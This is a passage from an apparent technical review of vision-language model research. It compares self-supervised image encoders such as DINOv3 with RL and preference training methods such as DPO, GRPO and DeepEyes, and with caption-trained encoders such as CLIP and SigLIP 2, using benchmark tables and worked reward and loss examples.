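According to the original DINOv3 report, Siméoni and colleagues selected their training data from a pool of about 17 billion images. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) mistakenly gives the size of that pool as the number of images DINOv3 was trained on. Siméoni and colleagues grouped the pool into clusters of similar images and sampled evenly across the clusters, which gave 1,689 million images. They then added images that resembled those in chosen datasets, along with some public datasets including ImageNet, without using the labels. The main run took a million steps of 4,096 images each, or about 4.1 billion images counting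 repeats, so it could not have gone through all 17 billion even once.

The selection also brings human judgement into a method that uses no labels. One training step in ten used only images from ImageNet, a collection that people assembled around named objects.

In earlier attempts to scale up this method, segmentation accuracy eventually fell during training even as ImageNet accuracy kept rising. The encoder produces one vector that summarises the whole image, which tasks such as naming the main object rely on, and one vector per patch, which segmentation and depth estimation rely on. Researchers call the patch vectors dense features. Segmentation accuracy peaked at around 200,000 steps and then declined, in the largest model to below its early level.

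Siméoni and colleagues compared each patch's vector with the others in the same image. At 200,000 training steps, a patch's vector resembled those of its neighbours on the same object. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. The patch vectors had drifted toward the summary vector, so they carried less information about their own location.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses a table of similarities. For an image with $P$ patches, let $\mathbf{X}_S$ be the matrix whose $P$ rows are the student's patch vectors, each scaled to length 1. The product $\mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top$ is a $P \times P$ table, called a Gram matrix, with the similarity of every patch to every other. $\mathbf{X}_G$ holds the same vectors from an earlier copy of the network, saved when its dense features were still good. The added loss is

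$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

that is, the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The features themselves can keep changing as long as the pattern of similarities stays close to the old one. This is why the remedy doesn't simply undo the later training.

The researchers turned on the anchor only after a million steps, and the damaged features improved within 10,000 more. In their comparison, a linear probe for segmentation on the ADE20k benchmark rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when they computed the old copy's table from images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2 points. An anchor taken from the millionth step made results worse, because that copy's features had already degraded.

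The correction removed an obstacle to scaling, but until it was added, more self-supervised training made the features worse for half the tasks.

**Results with frozen features.** The table compares the largest DINOv3 model with DINOv2 and two language-supervised encoders, SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. None of the encoders was fine-tuned for the tasks. The first four rows use linear probes, and the last three compare features directly without any training.

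| Task | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object (ImageNet, %) | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Naming objects in hard photographs (ObjectNet, %) | 79.0 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k, overlap) | 55.9 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Depth (NYUv2, error, lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.372 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Matching points across views (NAVI, %) | 64.4 | 60.1 | 49.4 | 39.9 |
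| Tracking objects in video (DAVIS) | 83.3 | 76.6 | 62.9 | 49.8 |
| Finding the same landmark (Oxford, hard) | 60.7 | 58.2 | 25.1 | 32.7 |

DINOv3 classifies images almost as well as the two caption-trained encoders, which are slightly ahead on ImageNet, while DINOv2 falls more than 12 points behind all three on the hard photographs. DINOv3 leads the caption-trained encoders by a wide margin on every task that depends on where things are or on recognising a particular building. A plausible explanation is that training on a caption such as "a dog on a lawn" rewards an encoder for detecting the dog but does little to make it record the dog's outline.

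DINOv3 is several times larger than the others, but the pattern is the same when the models are of similar size. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller encoders to copy the large one. At about 300 million parameters each, DINOv3 scores 54.9 on ADE20k, SigLIP 2 43.6 and the Perception Encoder 39.7, while on ObjectNet all three are within 0.2 points of one another. The small DINOv3 did benefit from a 6.7-billion-parameter teacher, which the other two lacked.

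The margins are smaller in complete systems. DINOv3 reached 66.1 on the COCO object-detection benchmark with a 100-million-parameter detector on top of its frozen encoder, while the best rival reached 66.0 after training all of its 2 billion parameters for the task. So fine-tuning on labels can make up for most of a weaker encoder's shortcomings. DINOv3 has the advantage that one frozen network serves many tasks.

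The case for representation learning is strongest where captions hardly exist. Siméoni and colleagues used the same method to train a model on 493 million satellite images, then used its features to estimate the height of forests in France. The average error was 2.02 metres, compared with 2.42 for the previous best satellite encoder and 2.17 for the version trained on Instagram pictures.

### The same images, with and without captions

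Comparisons between released encoders don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and SigLIP from billions, so when a VLM did worse with DINOv2, either the method or the data could have been the reason. Fan, Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, set out to separate the two effects in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025).

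They took 2 billion captioned web images and trained two series of encoders, each with models of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters. One series, Web-DINO, used DINOv2's method on the images alone, and the other used CLIP's method on the images and captions. They then attached each frozen encoder to the same 8-billion-parameter language model, trained a projector and the language model the same way each time, and measured the results on 16 benchmarks of questions about images.

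CLIP led at small sizes but stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO kept improving and had a higher average than CLIP from 5 billion upward. CLIP kept its lead longest on questions about text and charts. Web-DINO caught up there only after Fan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 8 billion samples, which required repeating images.

| Encoder | Parameters | Image size (pixels) | Average score | Text and charts | Vision-centric questions |
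|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, same images | 2 billion | 224 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| Web-DINO, same images | 2 billion | 224 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| Web-DINO, only charts and documents | 2 billion | 224 | 53.7 | 40.4 | 56.2 |
| Web-DINO, 8 billion samples | 7 billion | 224 | 55.2 | 39.4 | 59.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.4 billion | 224 | 56.3 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| Web-DINO, 8 billion samples | 7 billion | 518 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 60.8 |
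| SigLIP 2 | 0.4 billion | 384 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2 | 1 billion | 518 | 47.9 | 21.2 | 55.3 |

The third row is the most surprising. Fan and colleagues used a small VLM to select the images that contained charts, tables or documents, 1.3% of the total, and trained Web-DINO on those alone for the same number of samples. Its score on text and charts rose by 13.6 points and passed CLIP's, although it trained on no captions. Its score on general questions fell by 2.1 points. This is the clearest sign that the gap between the methods had much to do with which images the encoders were trained on. The result still depends on language, though, because the VLM that selected the images was trained on it.

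MAE trained on the same images as Web-DINO beat it on text and charts at every model size but did worse on other tasks. Predicting pixels preserves thin strokes, which matter for reading a receipt but not for recognizing animals.

How far the result supports LeCun depends on the comparison. Web-DINO, which learns without captions, outperforms CLIP at the largest sizes when the two are matched in size and training data. But Fan and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed across sizes, so CLIP's plateau may partly reflect settings that suit smaller networks. SigLIP 2, which learns from captions as CLIP does, does slightly better than the largest Web-DINO at 224 pixels with about one seventeenth of the parameters, though it trained on 45 billion samples to Web-DINO's 8 billion. Web-DINO still used about three times as much training compute, crudely measured as parameters times samples.

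Siméoni and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO on segmentation. It scored 42.7, the same as SigLIP 2 and 13 points behind DINOv3. So neither a large model nor training without captions is enough by itself to produce good dense features. DINOv3's lead must be due in good part to its images, its Gram anchoring and its extra training at high resolution.

### Six encoders on outdoor scenes

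In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders of about 300 million parameters on pictures from four robot platforms driving or walking over rough ground. The task was to assign each pixel to one of 56 categories. They gave each encoder the same decoder and fine-tuned them all for the same number of steps.

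| Encoder | What it learned from | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-MIM | Hidden patches | 68.34 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 67.54 |
| EVA02-CLIP | Matching captions | 66.89 |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching captions | 66.20 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | Matching captions | 64.43 |
| AIMv2 | Predicting the next patch and the caption | 63.63 |

The spread is 4.7 points, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to pretraining alone. Nothing after pretraining differed, but these are released encoders that also differ in training images and amount of training, so the objective may not explain the spread. The three caption-matching encoders differ by 2.5 points, while DINOv3 beats the best of them by only 0.65. EVA-02, which scored highest, learned from captions indirectly, because its masked training has the network predict the features of a CLIP-style encoder.

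The researchers also conclude that pretraining matters more than the decoder, but their own results make this doubtful. In a separate test with a larger DINOv3, replacing the decoder with a simpler one lowered the score from 74.68 to 70.03, a drop of 4.65 points and about the same as the whole spread between encoders. Their result on encoder size is firmer. Under the same longer schedule, a self-supervised encoder with 840 million parameters scored 74.68, while one with 3 billion parameters trained on ordinary labels scored 66.05.

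### Depth, 3D and video

Some of the best specialist systems start from self-supervised features. VGGT, the network whose 3D reconstruction error was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's in the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, starts from DINOv2. So does Depth Anything V2, which learns to estimate depth from computer-generated scenes, where the exact distance to every point is known. Networks trained on such scenes often fail on real photographs. DINOv2's features transfer from these scenes to real photographs, but those of SAM, a model trained to segment objects, do not.

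Siméoni and colleagues swapped DINOv3 into both systems. In VGGT the gains were small but appeared on every task. For example, camera-position accuracy rose from 85.3 to 86.3 on one dataset and from 88.2 to 89.6 on another. In the depth system they kept the encoder frozen, and the error fell from 13.1 to 5.4 on one set of real scenes but only from 4.4 to 4.3 on indoor rooms. Both systems also depend on exact 3D training data, so representation learning deserves only part of the credit for them.

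Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies I-JEPA's idea to video. It hides parts of a clip and predicts their features, which forces the network to model how things move. It scored 75.4% on Something-Something V2, a benchmark of everyday actions in which the motion matters more than the objects, against 70.8% for DINOv3 and 70.4% for the Perception Encoder. On Kinetics-400, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action, it trailed both by about four points.

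Meta researchers also applied V-JEPA 2 to robots. They trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to forecast how the features will change after a given arm movement. To carry out a task, the controller searches for movements whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. The system picked up and placed objects in laboratories that were not in the training data, and its training used no reward at any stage. The demonstration is small, but it is the kind of evidence LeCun's side needs, because control is RL's traditional domain.

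*Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (Spencer, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports less favourable results. It used frozen encoders to recognise which of 19 phases an eye operation had reached, with only 115 labelled videos. The largest DINOv3 was best, with 83.4% accuracy. An older video network trained on human labels got 79.8%, ahead of both versions of V-JEPA 2 (77.9% and 76.0%) and a small DINOv3 (78.4%). The researchers suspect that V-JEPA 2 did worse because they computed its features only at every fourth frame, which may have blurred quick transitions. They also continued the self-supervised training of a mid-sized DINOv3 on 1,000 unlabelled videos of similar operations, but its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.8%.

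### Why the leading vision-language models use other encoders

Most VLM developers have not chosen self-supervised features, which is awkward for the claim that these features are so good. Fan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and gave weak results on text and charts as one reason. Alibaba built Qwen3-VL on SigLIP 2, and the scores above made SigLIP 2 an easy choice over DINOv2.

Web-DINO shows that the weakness isn't inherent in learning without captions, but removing it took an encoder 17 times as large, and a VLM has to run its encoder on every image a user submits. A caption contains far less information than the picture, but most of it concerns things people ask about, so training on captions leads a small encoder to spend its capacity on those things. Training a text encoder afterwards to match DINOv3's features does not fully make up for the lack of captions. When Siméoni and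 colleagues tried it with a 300-million-parameter DINOv3, the system found the right caption for an image 63.7% of the time, against 71.4% for SigLIP 2.

A defender of self-supervision can point out that question-answering benchmarks reward naming and reading. General models remain weak at measuring and at reproducing a scene exactly, the tasks on which DINOv3's features have their largest lead. A linear probe shows only that the information is in the features. A VLM with such features would not necessarily perceive images better, because its language model would still have to learn to use that information.

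The two kinds of encoder also overlap in how they are trained. SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction to caption matching, partly to improve its dense features, so Qwen3-VL's vision was trained partly with methods from the same family as DINO. The objection therefore counts against learning from images alone, but it does little to weaken the broader claim that pretraining supplies the features, since SigLIP 2 learned its features before any reward was involved.

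## The case for reinforcement learning

People who credit RL with recent progress can accept nearly everything in the case for pretraining. The encoder learned its features from billions of images, and RL starts from those features. But if a new model shares its features with an older one and still reads charts better, the improvement must come from how the rest of the model uses them. Proponents argue that RL is well suited to improving how the model uses its features because it trains the model on its own answers, while SFT can only train it on answers from elsewhere.

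*From Structure to Synergy*, a recent survey by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a similar progression in work on perception in VLMs, from redesigned encoders to new decoders, then to models that call tools, and most recently to instruction-based and RL methods that leave the architecture unchanged. The survey notes that these stages overlap. The progression shows where researchers put their effort, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of training methods.

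### Preference pairs against example answers

Song and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for vision. They built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and SigLIP 2 encoders of 86 million to 1 billion. Every model went through the same first stage, which trained the projector on 558,000 captioned images, then all the parameters on about 3.2 million questions, dialogues and captions. The second stage used 20,000 items from a public dataset, each with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They trained one copy of each model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs, then scored both on 16 benchmarks.

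With a 3-billion-parameter language model and a mid-sized encoder, the DPO version scored 4.2 points higher on questions about charts and text. It led by 2.4 points on vision-centred questions, such as those about depth or small visual differences, and by only 0.3 on questions that require scientific or mathematical knowledge. Most of the chart and text gain came from ChartQA, where the DPO version led 65.4 to 55.1. Its lead on the other three benchmarks in that group was 1.8 to 2.7 points.

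Song and colleagues also varied the amount of second-stage data, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The scores are averages over the 16 benchmarks.

| Training items | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| 5,000 | 57.6 | 60.6 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| 20,000 | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| 40,000 | 59.5 | 61.3 |

The paper's most striking result is that DPO with 3,000 items beat SFT with 40,000. But DPO's scores are suspiciously flat. Thirteen times as much data added only 0.9 points, and 3,000 items fill only about 12 batches at the paper's batch size. Either the model gains nearly all it can from DPO in a dozen updates, or it already scored close to 60 before the second stage and a little SFT lowered its score. The tables can't separate these explanations because they don't include the model's score before the second stage. In a longer series, DPO's score peaked at 61.4 with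 60,000 items and fell to 54.7 with 150,000, though the researchers kept the other settings fixed and think that better ones would reduce the drop.

DPO may teach visual detail efficiently because its loss depends on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, so any words the answers share at the start cancel out. In one example, the question is whether there are curtains on the window. Both answers begin by saying that there are, then one describes a floral pattern and the other says the curtains look white. The whole training signal comes from the words after the answers diverge, which describe the look of the curtains. SFT spreads its loss over every word of the chosen answer, including "Yes, there are".

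Song and colleagues checked this by tracing the loss back to the encoder to see which patches' features it would change most. With DPO, the largest changes were in the part of the image the question was about, while with SFT they were more scattered. The two methods produced similar patterns when the request was to describe the whole photo.

Some of DPO's advantage is unrelated to vision, though. On MMLU, a text-only exam of general knowledge, the DPO version of the 1.5-billion model scored 46.8 and the SFT version 34.7, a gap about six times as large as the one on the image benchmarks. Song and colleagues suspect that the preference data overlaps with MMLU's subjects. SFT may also have erased more of what the language model already knew.

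The dataset may have favoured DPO as well, since it was made for preference training. When the researchers kept only items whose chosen answer had fewer than 30 words, DPO's lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 1.7 to 0.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The remaining leads are small enough that I would want several training runs of each method before relying on them.

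### What happened to the encoder

Because both methods updated every parameter, Song and colleagues could also test the encoder separately. They detached the vision parts from the language model, froze them and trained a linear probe on ImageNet. With a 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 encoder and the 3-billion-parameter language model, features from the DPO version scored 1.83 points higher than those from the SFT version. On a segmentation probe, DPO's advantage with a CLIP encoder was 1.08 points. The size of the language model attached during training mattered more than the method, as replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion one raised the ImageNet score by 4.4 points.

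The 1.83 points are DPO's lead over SFT, so they don't show that DPO improved on the encoder from before post-training. The probe was also trained on only 50,000 images, using the projector's output instead of the encoder's. Scores under these conditions are low. One pair of models scored 48.5% and 50.5%, while Siméoni and colleagues measured 89.1% for a SigLIP 2 encoder with a standard probe. DPO also scored higher than SFT when a second probe used the encoder's own output.

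The researchers turned this into a recipe called PIVOT (Preference-Instructed Vision Optimization):

1. Attach an existing encoder to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.
2. Train both on about 3 million examples, then with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs.
3. Detach the encoder and freeze it.
4. Connect it to a fresh language model, and train only the projector and that language model.

The table gives the average benchmark score of the final VLM. In the "SFT only" column, SFT replaces DPO in step 2.

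| Encoder | Parameters | Original | SFT only | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 400 million | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 400 million | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| CLIP | 303 million | 46.3 | n/a | 49.5 |
| DINOv2 | 1 billion | 40.9 | n/a | 43.6 |
| MAE | 632 million | 36.8 | n/a | 39.7 |

After PIVOT training, the SigLIP 2 encoder with 400 million parameters beats the original encoder with 1 billion, and the older SigLIP beats SigLIP 2. The claim that PIVOT's 18 hours of training use less than 1% of the resources needed for pretraining is based on comparing its eight processors and 3 million samples with the roughly 2,000 chips and 40 billion samples used for SigLIP 2.

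SFT accounts for 2.2 of the 3.2 points gained in the second row. Training an encoder through a language model evidently helps, whichever method comes last. DPO adds another 1.0 to 1.3 points in the three rows that allow the comparison. PIVOT doesn't make up for missing pretraining. DINOv2 with PIVOT still scores below the original CLIP, and its score on charts and text rose only from 17.6 to 18.7, while SigLIP 2's rose from 46.6 to 53.9.

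The benefit shrinks if the next developer trains the encoder too. When Song and colleagues updated all parameters in step 4, PIVOT's lead for the 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 fell from 3.2 points to 0.7.

### If DPO does not count as RL

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a supervised objective without the RL loop. By that definition, PIVOT and the results on data size are evidence for learning from contrasts. Song and colleagues say their comparison would be stronger if SFT also received the rejected answers.

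Their evidence for RL in the narrower sense is one experiment with GRPO and one with PPO, an older RL method that uses a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 1,500 steps on drawing boxes around objects, and another copy with SFT. The GRPO copy averaged 65.9 on the 16 benchmarks and the SFT copy 62.8. The gaps were again widest on charts and text (4.3 points) and vision-centred questions (3.4), and smaller on knowledge (1.7). The GRPO copy also scored 1.93 points higher on the ImageNet probe.

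The pattern carries over from DPO to GRPO, at least for one small model on one task. It would be odd for practice in drawing boxes to help a model read charts, so it is more likely that both methods disturbed a skill the model already had and GRPO disturbed it less.

The PPO result is weaker evidence. An older 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.6 with PPO and 33.1 with SFT, but other researchers had trained the PPO version, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model that had no equivalent in the SFT training.

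### Turning a picture into a reward

GRPO needs a program that can score an answer. If the task is to name a flower, the program compares the model's answer with the correct species. If the task is to find an object, the program usually computes intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose the true box is 200 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels too far right. The boxes share 150 × 200 = 30,000 square pixels and together cover 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 100 pixels too far right, they share 20,000 and cover 60,000, so the IoU is about 0.33.

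*Visual-RFT*, by its own account the first system to use GRPO for visual perception, built its reward on this measure.

 

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, extended *Visual-RFT* (2025) and give the reward in full. For an answer with $n$ boxes it is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IoU}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + R_{\text{format}}$$

An IoU below 0.5 counts as 0. The model also states a confidence $c_i$ for each box, and $r_i$ is $c_i$ if the box matches a real object and $1-c_i$ if it doesn't, so a confident miss costs more than a doubtful one. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards an answer laid out as the prompt requires. Here are four invented answers to one question, with a format reward of 1 for each:

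| Answer | Overlap part | Confidence part | Total reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, IoU 0.6, confidence 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.50 | +1.26 |
| The same box, plus one with IoU 0.33 and confidence 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.05 | +0.37 |
| Only the box with IoU 0.33, confidence 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 | −0.12 |
| Only the box with IoU 0.33, confidence 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −1.50 |

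GRPO makes the first answer more likely and the last one much less likely. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives the example of a stricter reward, which is 1 only when the IoU reaches 0.9. With that reward, all four answers would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

As written, the formula averages only over the boxes the model drew, so an answer that perfectly boxes one of three dogs scores as well as one that perfectly boxes all three.

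Liu and colleagues compared this kind of training with SFT on very small datasets. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL models. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show standard scores for detection or overlap.

| Task | Model size | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming species and vehicles, 1 image per category | 2 billion | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| The same, 8 images per category | 2 billion | 56.0 | 60.3 | 85.1 |
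| Detecting 8 kinds of object, 1 image each | 2 billion | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| The same, 8 images each | 2 billion | 19.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| Detecting 17 kinds of object absent from training | 2 billion | 9.6 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
| The same | 7 billion | 25.0 | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| Finding an object from an indirect description | 2 billion | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| The same | 7 billion | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

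Unlike Song and colleagues' main tables, this one includes the model before training, so it shows that RL's advantage over SFT can't come entirely from SFT making the model worse. The most extreme case is a set of car photographs, where training on one image per category lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 30.0% with SFT and raised it to 93.8% with RL. One photograph per category can hardly teach a network to tell dozens of similar cars apart. The model probably already had the features and the names, and RL taught it to use them. This is very close to what proponents of RL claim, and it also shows how much the result depends on pretraining.

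RL's lead over SFT is smaller in the larger model, falling from 11.2 points to 5.4 on the 17 unseen kinds of object and from 9.3 to 4.8 on indirect descriptions. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a reason not to assume that the margins hold for models a hundred times larger.

### Generalising to new conditions

The result on unseen objects is an instance of the broader claim in the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained VLMs with PPO and with SFT on two visual tasks, a card game and navigation, and then tested them under changed conditions. In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards shown in an image to make 24, and the values of the face cards change between training and testing. The models trained with RL generalized better than those trained with SFT.

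These tasks are far from ordinary questions about images, and applying a new rule for the face cards is more reasoning than perception. Song and colleagues ran a similar test on their 16 benchmarks, replacing part of the second-stage data with answers in an unfamiliar style, either longer than 100 words or containing special reasoning markers. The SFT version of their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 62.2 with none of this data and 53.2 with 80%, while the DPO version hardly changed. On vision-centred questions the gap reached 17.9 points.

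The claim that RL generalizes may therefore partly reflect that RL changes the model less than SFT does. GRPO and PPO train on answers the model itself wrote, and DPO measures every change against a reference model. SFT trains the model toward text it might never have produced, and can overwrite other abilities. Preserving those abilities is an advantage of RL for developers, but it is different from learning to see better.

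### Training a model to look again

A language model can't recover a detail that the encoder missed, but it can have the encoder process part of the image again. Suppose the system shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 before encoding it. A number plate 80 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide, little more than one 14-pixel patch. If the model crops that region from the original, the plate is 80 pixels wide again and covers about six patches. A model that learns when and where to crop gets more visual information from the same encoder.

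*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this with GRPO. After each piece of reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a region. If it writes coordinates, a program crops that region from the original image and adds it to the model's input, and the model continues. The reward has one part for a correct answer, one for format, and a bonus for zooming in that the model receives only if its answer is correct.

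In early attempts, the model seldom zoomed in and often chose the wrong place when it did. Besides adding the bonus, the researchers dropped training questions that the starting model always or never got right, and kept questions about fine detail only if seeing the correct region made them solvable. Training took 80 rounds of 256 questions, with 16 answers per question, or about 330,000 answers.

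Liu and colleagues extended the idea to code. They rotated, darkened or blurred images, or added noise to them. They then rewarded the model for its final answer and for writing code that could run, whatever the code did. In preliminary experiments, a stricter reward for correct code had made the model settle on a few fixed solutions. After training on 1,200 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 18.6 points on the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

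Neither result shows that the tool was responsible. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. They trained on about 15,000 questions, rewarded only the final answer, and kept the encoder frozen. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks of fine visual detail.

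The improvement with the tool is then the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{change in accuracy with the tool}}_{f_{\text{w}}} = \underbrace{\text{change without it}}_{f_{\text{wo}}} + \underbrace{\text{change in the gap between them}}_{\Delta_{\text{tool}}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 40 to 60 with the tool and from 45 to 60 without it, 15 of the 20 points came from improvement that doesn't need the tool. Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training. The tool's share was 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the part due to the tool was negative, because accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it.

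They also ran the same RL without a tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without it and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Both models had apparently started near 50%. Outcome rewards therefore made answers to questions about fine detail much more accurate, and access to the tool during training made almost no difference to the gain measured without it.

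The models learned to use the tool with less harm, for example by spoiling fewer answers they would have got right without it, but they made little progress on questions they couldn't solve without it. Ma and colleagues examined failures that persisted to the end of Qwen2.5-VL's training. In 82 of 100 sampled cases where the model hadn't cropped, it should have. Of 99 cases where it had cropped, it chose the wrong region in 52, and in 37 it answered wrongly even though the crop contained the answer.

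This supports RL as a source of progress but not the idea that it works by teaching models to look again. The study covers one tool and two small models and has no SFT run for comparison.

### Scores before and after RL

The clearest evidence on where RL helps would be a model's scores on perception and reasoning benchmarks before and after RL training. Zheng and colleagues report these scores for *DeepEyes* and its starting model.

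| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Small details in large photographs | 71.2 | 90.1 | +18.9 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Details in very large images | 65.3 | 72.6 | +7.3 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Details in large images | 68.8 | 75.1 | +6.3 |
| POPE | Not reporting absent objects | 85.9 | 87.7 | +1.8 |
| refCOCO | Locating a described object | 89.1 | 89.8 | +0.7 |
| WeMath | Mathematics with figures | 34.6 | 38.9 | +4.3 |
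| LogicVista | Logic puzzles | 45.9 | 47.7 | +1.8 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics with figures | 45.6 | 47.3 | +1.7 |
| MathVision | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 26.6 | +1.0 |

The large gains were all in finding details in big images, which the tool and most of the data selection were meant to improve. Scores on ordinary object location barely changed, perhaps because the starting model already scored near 90. Mathematics and logic scores rose by one to four points. Wu, Lin and colleagues found the reverse on their rendered puzzles, where RL improved reasoning more than perception. The difference probably comes more from the training questions and the tool than from anything general about RL.

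MME-RealWorld-Lite is a benchmark of everyday high-resolution images with separate perception and reasoning questions. Scores on both types rose equally, by an average of 9.6 points across the categories of each type. Reasoning about a busy street scene depends on finding the right car first, so better perception raises both scores.

The V* figure deserves some caution because the training data included questions from the V* training set, which makes the test similar to what the model practised. *DeepEyesV2* (2025), which introduces the successor, reports a V* score of 85.6 for the original model using different evaluation software, though it reproduced the earlier HR-Bench scores. That would still be a gain of about 14 points. Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters scored 87.9 without this training, so RL brought the 7-billion-parameter model to roughly the level of one more than four times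 its size.

*DeepEyes* learned to zoom from reward alone, without supervised examples, which Zheng and colleagues presented as a strength. For its successor, the developers added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

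## The case that captions, labels and tools explain more than either

A third explanation is that much of the progress credited to self-supervision or RL comes from human-made captions and labels, better-chosen data, larger images and outside tools. The supervised examples added to the second version of *DeepEyes* are a small instance of this. The results behind the other two explanations already include a good deal of such help. A VLM picked the images from which Web-DINO learned to read charts, and Claude Fable 5 did far better on ActiveVision once it could write code. The claims about each kind of help are separate, and some have much stronger support than others.

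### How an encoder learns from captions

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One network turns each image into a vector, and another turns each caption into a vector of the same size. Both vectors are scaled to length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vectors for image $i$ and caption $j$, which is near 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The contrastive loss is

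$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ with its own caption out of all $N$ captions. The second is the probability of matching caption $i$ with its own image. As in DINOv3, $\tau$ is the temperature. Here is an invented batch of three pairs, with the scores already divided by $\tau$:

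| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo of a dog on a lawn** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Photo of a dog on a beach** | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Photo of a red car** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model matches the first photo to its own caption with probability $e^4/(e^4+e^3+e^0) = 0.72$, and the car photo to its own with probability 0.96. The table is symmetric, so matching captions to photos gives the same numbers, and the loss is about 0.23. The two dog photos account for 95% of the loss. To reduce it much further, the image encoder has to record the lawn and the beach. If the batch held only one dog photo, its probability would also be 0.96, and the encoder could ignore the background with little effect on the loss.

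What the encoder learns from a photo depends on the other photos in the batch, and a bigger batch is more likely to contain a near-match. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) doubled the batch from about 32,000 pairs to 64,000, which also doubled the number of samples the encoder saw. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.6 points, and the average over six image-recognition tests, most of them harder than ImageNet, rose by 1.1.

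### SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder

SigLIP replaced the choice among $N$ captions with a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of image and caption:

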